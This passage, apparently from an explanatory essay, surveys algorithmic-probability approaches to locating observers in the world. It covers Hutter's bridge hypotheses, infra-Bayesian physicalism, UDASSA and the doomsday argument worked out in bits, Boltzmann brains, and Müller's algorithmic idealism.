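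In Hutter's terms, a bridge hypothesis is an observer program, and the two extreme rows of the table correspond to two known ways it can go wrong. If bridges can be arbitrarily complicated, a single pebble can serve as the entire physical world, with a separate rule tying each of its atoms to some elaborate experience. If bridges must be extremely simple, the reasoner will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like its own sensations. Hutter's total counts complexity in the bridge at the same rate as complexity in the physics, so moving complexity from the physics into the bridge barely changes the total. This is a problem for a reasoner that has to repair its own hardware, because it needs to know which part of its theory describes the hardware.

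### From sensory nerves to whole brains

Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, builds directly on Hutter's observer localization but changes what counts as experience. Hutter uses the signals in the sensory nerves. Leuenberger objects that damage to the visual cortex can alter what a person sees while those signals stay the same, so he replaces them with a sequence of states of the whole brain, which he calls mind-states.

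The prior probability of a mind-state then factors, up to a constant, into the probability of the universe's physical history and the probability that a random program extracts the mind-state from that history. These factors correspond to q and s. Leuenberger puts the brain's memory capacity in the petabyte range, so spelling out a randomly assembled human mind-state would take about 10^16 bits. He argues that the shortest description of a brain that really existed is orders of magnitude shorter, because it generates the universe from short laws and then picks out the brain.

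Using brain states resolves the objection about the visual cortex but does not change the division between q and s. Leuenberger assumes that the shortest description of each mind-state computes the history of the universe along the way, which is close to what Hutter hoped to find evidence for.

### An agent that looks for its own code

Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, start from AIXI's defects and remove the free choice of bridge rule. They suspect that a bridge rule takes more bits to specify than the laws of physics do. Most of the rule's bits would describe perception, which Hutter's 111-bit address leaves out.

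Kosoy and Appel argue that practical learners can have far more trouble with a long bridge rule than a Solomonoff predictor, which learns a thousand-bit rule after about a thousand bits' worth of mistakes. For example, an agent that must guess a password, with no credit for near misses, needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the password's length. They also describe an error that more data might not correct. If someone throws a towel over an agent's camera, "all pixels are black" is a very short description of the agent's percepts. For AIXI, a theory in which the laws of physics change whenever the pixels go black is therefore only a few bits longer than one in which they stay the same. No physicist would take that theory seriously, because the same event is enormously complicated to describe in terms of particles.

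Their agent holds hypotheses about the universe as a whole, with no privileged viewpoint. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview with Filan, Kosoy explains how the agent gets predictions from these hypotheses. The agent knows its own source code and searches the hypothetical universe for places where that code is running. It should expect to see the inputs the code receives there. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which computations a universe runs, and it is the same for every hypothesis. A physical theory therefore can't be hidden in an adjustable s, as it can in Hutter's scheme.

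The method has its own drawbacks. The agent must hold "infra-Bayesian" beliefs, which use a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and must judge each plan by its worst case in the set. With ordinary probabilities, the bridge transform counts more or less every program as running all the time. The agent must also never consider an outcome worse because more computations run in it. The destruction of the universe is then always the worst possible outcome, although people can easily imagine worse ones. In comments published with *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy calls this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory and says that every solution she knows of requires accepting something philosophically strange. The method also suits an AI better than a physicist, because it searches for the agent's source code and a physicist has no listing of his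 own.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Hutter returned to the agent's place in the world in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which he co-authored. Like Kosoy and Appel's work, the paper starts from AIXI rather than from Hutter's paper on theories of everything. AIXI predicts its percepts but treats its actions as free choices made from outside the environment, whereas the new agents predict both. Each of their hypotheses is a "universe" that includes the agent's behaviour and its surroundings, and a Solomonoff prior favours simpler universes.

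When the agent predicts itself, it also gains information about others. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the same code can describe much of both. The prior therefore links the agent's actions to what others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. An embedded agent facing an exact copy of itself expects the copy to make the same choice, so it has a reason to cooperate.

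Such forecasts are reliable only if the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses. This is hard to arrange when the universe contains the agent, since AIXI is too complex to appear in any of its own hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues solve the problem with reflective oracles, idealized devices that answer questions about programs which can themselves consult the oracle. Unlike AIXI, their agents are therefore part of the universes they consider. But a "universe" in this theory is still a hypothesis about one agent's sequence of actions and percepts. It has no separate program for finding that agent in a larger world, so the information needed to locate the agent is not counted separately from the rest of the hypothesis.

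## What the cost of location implies for anthropic puzzles

Anthropic reasoning concerns what you can infer from your existence and your location. Most of the debate is about two rules that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of a "reference class", a chosen class of observers who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you also give more credence to worlds that contain more observers in your situation.

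Suppose a fair coin decides whether one person or ten people wake up in identical closed rooms, and you wake up in such a room. SSA leaves the odds even, because everyone in either world has your experience. SIA makes the ten-room world ten times as likely as the one-room world, which gives it a probability of 91 per cent. With a trillion rooms instead of ten, SIA would make you nearly certain how the coin landed without looking at anything. Bostrom calls this the problem of the presumptuous philosopher, since any theory could become more credible just by positing a huge number of observers.

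Hutter lists three differences between his universal self-sampling assumption and the anthropic one. His assumption samples from all locations, not only from observers, so he doesn't have to decide who counts as an observer. It is also completely formal. Finally, it uses your own record of experience instead of a reference class, excluding every location that doesn't produce that record. He grants that the two principles are related, because the record includes sightings of other people, so the remaining locations belong to reasonable observers anyway.

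In his abstract, Hutter also promises to criticize the doomsday argument, which uses SSA to infer that humanity will probably end soon, but he mentions doomsday arguments only in passing and calculates nothing. One can do a calculation with his formulas, but the result depends on how one adds up programs and writes addresses.

### Adding up all the programs

A closely related idea, UDASSA, is older than Hutter's paper. Wei Dai proposed it on the everything-list in the late 1990s, and Finney (2005) set it out on the same list in *UD + ASSA*. The name stands for "universal distribution" plus "absolute self-selection assumption". The universal distribution is essentially the Solomonoff prior, and the probability it gives to a pattern of information is called the pattern's "measure". The self-selection assumption, as Finney's later *Summary of UDASSA* describes it, treats your present moment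 of experience as a random draw from all such moments. Together they imply that you are more likely to be a pattern with a high measure.

Finney suspected that most of the measure of observers like us comes from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe and one that selects the observer, which correspond to Hutter's q and s. Hutter keeps only the shortest pair, whereas UDASSA adds up all the programs that print the same experience, so in Finney's words "copies count". Finney admitted that the rule seems to allow you to be a table or the number 3. He answered by considering only patterns of roughly our nature and complexity, which brings back the kind of reference class Hutter wanted to avoid.

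The sum is easy to work out in a simple case. A program q prints a world with N observers, and k of them have exactly your data. Number the observers and write all the numbers at the same length. Each address takes log2 N bits and so has a weight of 1/N. Leaving aside the code that all the addresses share, the programs that print your data give the world a total weight of

2^−Length(q) × k/N.

The fraction k/N is the chance that a random draw from the N observers picks someone with your data, so this is SSA. Hutter's own rule gives 2^−Length(q) × 1/N whether k is one or a million, because it counts only the shortest pair.

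Another way of writing the addresses keeps each room's address the same length however many rooms the world has. Room 1 has the address 0, room 2 has 10, room 3 has 110, and so on, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. In the coin example, the one-room world gets a weight of 1/2 and the ten-room world gets 1023/1024, so the ten-room world has a probability of about 67 per cent. Extra copies add weight, as in SIA, but replacing the ten rooms with a million would still give about 67 per cent, whereas SIA would give 99.9999 per cent.

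The machine must be able to tell where an address ends, so no address can be the beginning of another. The weights of the addresses in any such code add up to at most 1, so a world's weight cannot exceed 2^−Length(q), however many copies of you it contains. This removes the presumptuous philosopher's reason for favoring theories with more observers.

The choice of reference class also becomes a question of program length. Extra code can restrict the numbering to a narrower group, which shortens the addresses. Narrowing the group a thousandfold shortens each address by about ten bits, so the total program is shorter if the extra code takes fewer bits than that.

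### The doomsday argument in bits

Suppose about 10^11 people have been born so far and you are roughly the latest. If N people will ever live, your chance under SSA of having your particular birth rank is 1/N. Your birth rank therefore favors a total of 2 × 10^11 people over 2 × 10^14 by a factor of a thousand, and over 2 × 10^20 by a factor of a billion. SIA cancels this effect exactly because it multiplies each world's weight by N.

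In Hutter's terms, the question is how many bits it takes to specify your birth rank. The table compares a fixed-length index with the Elias delta code, a standard way to write whole numbers so that a reader can tell where each one ends. For the number 10^11, this code uses 11 bits to encode the number's length, which is 37 binary digits, then 36 bits for the digits after the leading 1.

| Humans ever born | Uniform index | Elias delta code | Shorter address |
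|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^11 | 38 bits | 47 bits | 38 bits |
| 2 × 10^14 | 48 bits | 47 bits | 47 bits |
| 2 × 10^20 | 68 bits | 47 bits | 47 bits |

The uniform index reproduces the doomsday argument, since ten extra bits reduce the weight of a long future by a factor of about a thousand, and thirty reduce it by a factor of about a billion. The Elias address stays at 47 bits whatever happens after your birth. Both addresses identify the same person, and the shorter one dominates the sum. A long future therefore adds at most nine bits compared with early extinction, which reduces its weight by a factor of at most about 500, even if 10^20 people are still to come.

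Even those nine bits are doubtful. To use the uniform index, the observer program has to run the world to its end and count everyone to determine how many digits to read. If that takes well over nine bits more code than decoding an Elias number, the Elias address gives the shorter description in every row and the argument for early doom disappears. Nobody has written either program, so the calculation shows that the penalty for a long future stops growing, but not whether there is a penalty.

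### Identical people with unequal odds

The Elias code gives the first human an address of one bit and you an address of 47 bits, so before learning your birth rank you should have expected to be one of the earliest people who ever lived. Critics of UDASSA find this implication the hardest to accept.

Suppose a million identical people are in numbered rooms, and the shortest way to pick out a person is to write the room number in binary. Suppose also that programs come from throws of a three-sided coin marked 0, 1 and "stop". Room 1 needs one digit and room 10 needs four (1010), so you are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as likely to be in room 1 as in room 10. Room 1,000,000 needs twenty digits, which makes it over a billion times less likely than room 1, even though the people are identical.

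Betting on such odds can lose money. Suppose someone wakes you twice, once in room 1 and once in room 2, and you cannot remember the other awakening. By the same reasoning, room 1 is three times as likely as room 2. A bet that wins $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2 then has an expected gain of $5, so you accept it both times and lose $40 overall.

A defender of UDASSA can reply that room numbers are surely not the shortest way to specify a person's location, but nobody knows what is. Suppose that heads creates ten people and tails creates ninety, and that their rooms differ in many ways, so that some have prime numbers on their doors and others contain large hats. SIA immediately gives heads a probability of 10 per cent, and SSA gives it 50 per cent. UDASSA gives no usable answer until someone finds the shortest programs that extract these people's experiences, and these programs depend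 on the choice of machine. A rough Bayesian calculation approximates an ideal one, but people who guess at the shortest extraction program have no comparable way of getting closer to the answer.

King and Ravid's *UDASSA* points to a partial defence, which extends the guarantee for Solomonoff's method to sampling assumptions. Under this guarantee, a rival assumption can do better only by a factor that depends on how complicated it is. That is reassuring over a lifetime of predictions but helps little with a single question about doomsday, where a 20-bit rival could gain a factor of about a million, which might decide the answer.

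The calculations so far also assume that a program divides into a world and an address, which Finney only suspected. The shortest program might use the same bits twice, for example by reading the code for the laws of physics again as a set of coordinates. Locating an observer at those coordinates would take unusually few extra bits, and one could no longer calculate the length of the address separately. Hutter's definition excludes this particular trick because s receives the world that q prints, not q itself. But Hutter requires the division without showing that the best explanation of our experience has that form.

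Dai started the idea but later gave it up. One difficulty Dai had raised is that UDASSA gives probabilities to moments of experience without linking them into lives. Suppose a machine copies you, and then copies the copy. UDASSA assigns a measure to each of the three resulting people, but doesn't settle whether you should have expected to remain the original with probability 1/2 or 1/3.

Dai's other example concerns a simulated person on a computer whose parts are two atoms thick. This computer could be split into two working computers, each one atom thick, so the thick one contains two addresses for the same experience and counts double. Moving the person to a thin computer would halve their measure, as would a coin toss that might end the simulation. Few people would be indifferent between the move and the coin toss, since the person wouldn't notice the move.

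### What unequal odds are good for

Even critics of UDASSA grant that its unequal weights can handle a world with infinitely many copies of you. Equal probabilities for infinitely many copies can't add up to 1, but weights that shrink as addresses get longer can, so infinite worlds need no special treatment.

The same feature helps with Boltzmann brains, which are brains with false memories that form through random fluctuations. Azhar and colleagues explain how they arise in the standard cosmological model if empty space is perfectly stable. The universe expands forever and approaches a temperature T of about 2 × 10^−34 electronvolts. A fluctuation with energy E then has a probability proportional to e^(−E/T). For a brain of 1.4 kilograms, E/T is about 4 × 10^69, so such brains are extremely rare. But over endless time, infinitely many form, including any number with exactly your memories,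 while ordinary observers live only during the comparatively brief era of stars.

If all observers count equally, you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain, but if observers with shorter addresses get more weight, you are almost certainly not. Suppose that an address consists of coordinates in space and time. Brains that form at random places then receive a share of the total weight about equal to the fraction of places they occupy, which is around e to the power of −4 × 10^69 however long the universe lasts. An ordinary observer has an address of a few hundred bits, and so a weight of 2 to the power of minus a few hundred, which is vastly larger. This conclusion is far more secure than the one about doomsday, because no plausible change in the code for addresses would close such a gap.

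### Counting everyone equally

Azhar and colleagues give observers equal weight and accept the consequences. If a theory allows several possible universes, their rule multiplies each universe's probability by the number of observers in it who share your beliefs about yourself and your surroundings.

In their example, a theory gives universe 1 a probability of 1/3 and universe 2 a probability of 2/3. Universe 1 contains one such observer, who is about to have a heart attack. Universe 2 contains two, and one of them is about to have a heart attack. Multiplying each universe's probability by its number of observers gives a total weight of 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3. The observers about to have a heart attack account for 1/3 + 2/3 = 1, so your own risk is 1 ÷ 5/3, or 60 per cent.

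Azhar and colleagues defend equal weights with a thought experiment about cloning. Five identical clones replace a sleeping person. Each has a number from 1 to 5 for the order of creation and another assigned at random. The clones guess both numbers, winning $10 for a correct guess and losing $1 for a wrong one, and the experimenters then clone each of them again. After 100 rounds, 99.77 per cent of the clones have won more than they have lost, whichever kind of number is counted. Azhar and colleagues argue that the clones could not tell from their records which series was random, so they have no reason to treat their place in the order of creation differently from a random draw. The example is a direct argument against giving the clone in room 1 better odds than the others.

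They deny that their rule commits them to SIA, because it compares universes within one theory and does not raise the probability of the theory itself. The result therefore depends on whether the uncertainty is within one theory or between rival theories, and a physicist could describe the same uncertainty either way. If a single theory includes the coin toss that creates one room or ten, waking up makes ten rooms ten times as likely as one. If one theory says that there is one room, a rival says that there are ten, and you start with even odds, the odds stay even after you wake up.

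Boltzmann brains remain a serious problem for this rule. Azhar and colleagues see no sound way to prove that a theory dominated by such brains is false. They reject these theories as useless because, if one were true, you would almost certainly be a Boltzmann brain with no reason to trust your memory or reasoning, and science would be impossible.

### Induction without a location

The physicist Markus Müller removes the location altogether. His *Law without law* starts from a single postulate, that universal induction determines the chances of what any observer sees next. *Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2025) applies the idea to a dying patient who has paid for a computer simulation of himself and wonders whether he will really wake up in it. Knowing everything about the hospital and the computer wouldn't settle the question, and neither would any outside test, since the simulated patient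 would report having woken up either way. Müller thinks the question still has an answer, in the form of a probability.

In this theory you are a "self state", a pattern that includes your memories and much that you are not conscious of. In the simplest version, the self state is a string of bits x, and the chance that the next bit is b is the Solomonoff probability of b given x. There is no further fact about where the pattern is. An ordinary brain and a Boltzmann brain may both represent it, but according to *Realism about the external world*, asking which of them you are is like asking whether the number five is the fingers on your left hand or those on your right.

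Müller's theory still includes a world, but he derives it instead of assuming it. Any computable world, together with a pointer that tracks one string of bits inside it, gives probabilities for that string. If K is the length of the shortest program that computes those probabilities, your experience will come to match that world with a probability of at least 2^−K. Like Hutter's total, K covers both the world and the pointer, but Müller needs only the probabilities of experience, and how the program divides between the two doesn't matter to him.

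You should expect whatever best continues your past. Ordinary life on Earth continues it far more compactly than a sudden dissolution into heat, so Müller concludes that you should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many there are. It also follows that cosmologists cannot reject a theory for containing too many Boltzmann brains, though Azhar and colleagues do reject theories on this ground.

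*Realism about the external world*, from July 2026, is a published debate between Müller and the philosopher Kelvin McQueen. McQueen objects that it is unclear what Müller's probabilities are probabilities of. If a self moves from one state to the next, there must be a fact about which states have a self in them. If your sister's self moved into a Boltzmann brain's experience, you would be left talking to a body with no self. If selves are just bundles of connected states, something has to connect those states. Ordinary accounts connect them through continuity in the physical world, which Müller has removed.

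Müller replies that all the successors of a state are equally conscious and that the theory needs no self beyond the states. He compares his probabilities to those of quantum theory, which physicists use successfully without agreeing on what they mean. The comparison is limited, as he concedes, because physicists can repeat a quantum experiment and count the results, but nobody can do that for the patient's question. He accepts that the interpretation needs more work.

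McQueen also objects that a Boltzmann brain's self state might register the surrounding chaos, which would make the brain's dissolution the likely continuation. Müller had earlier given a similar example, in which an insect crawls towards the edge of a table. Its nervous system may register the edge without the insect being aware of it, so its state already makes a fall likely. Müller answers McQueen that a brain formed by chance has almost no correlation with its surroundings, so its state contains no such information.

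That reply is convincing for nearly all Boltzmann brains. But the debate led Müller to concede a wider gap in the theory. Its probabilities depend on the whole self state, and people have access to only part of their own, so they cannot yet use the theory to decide what to believe.
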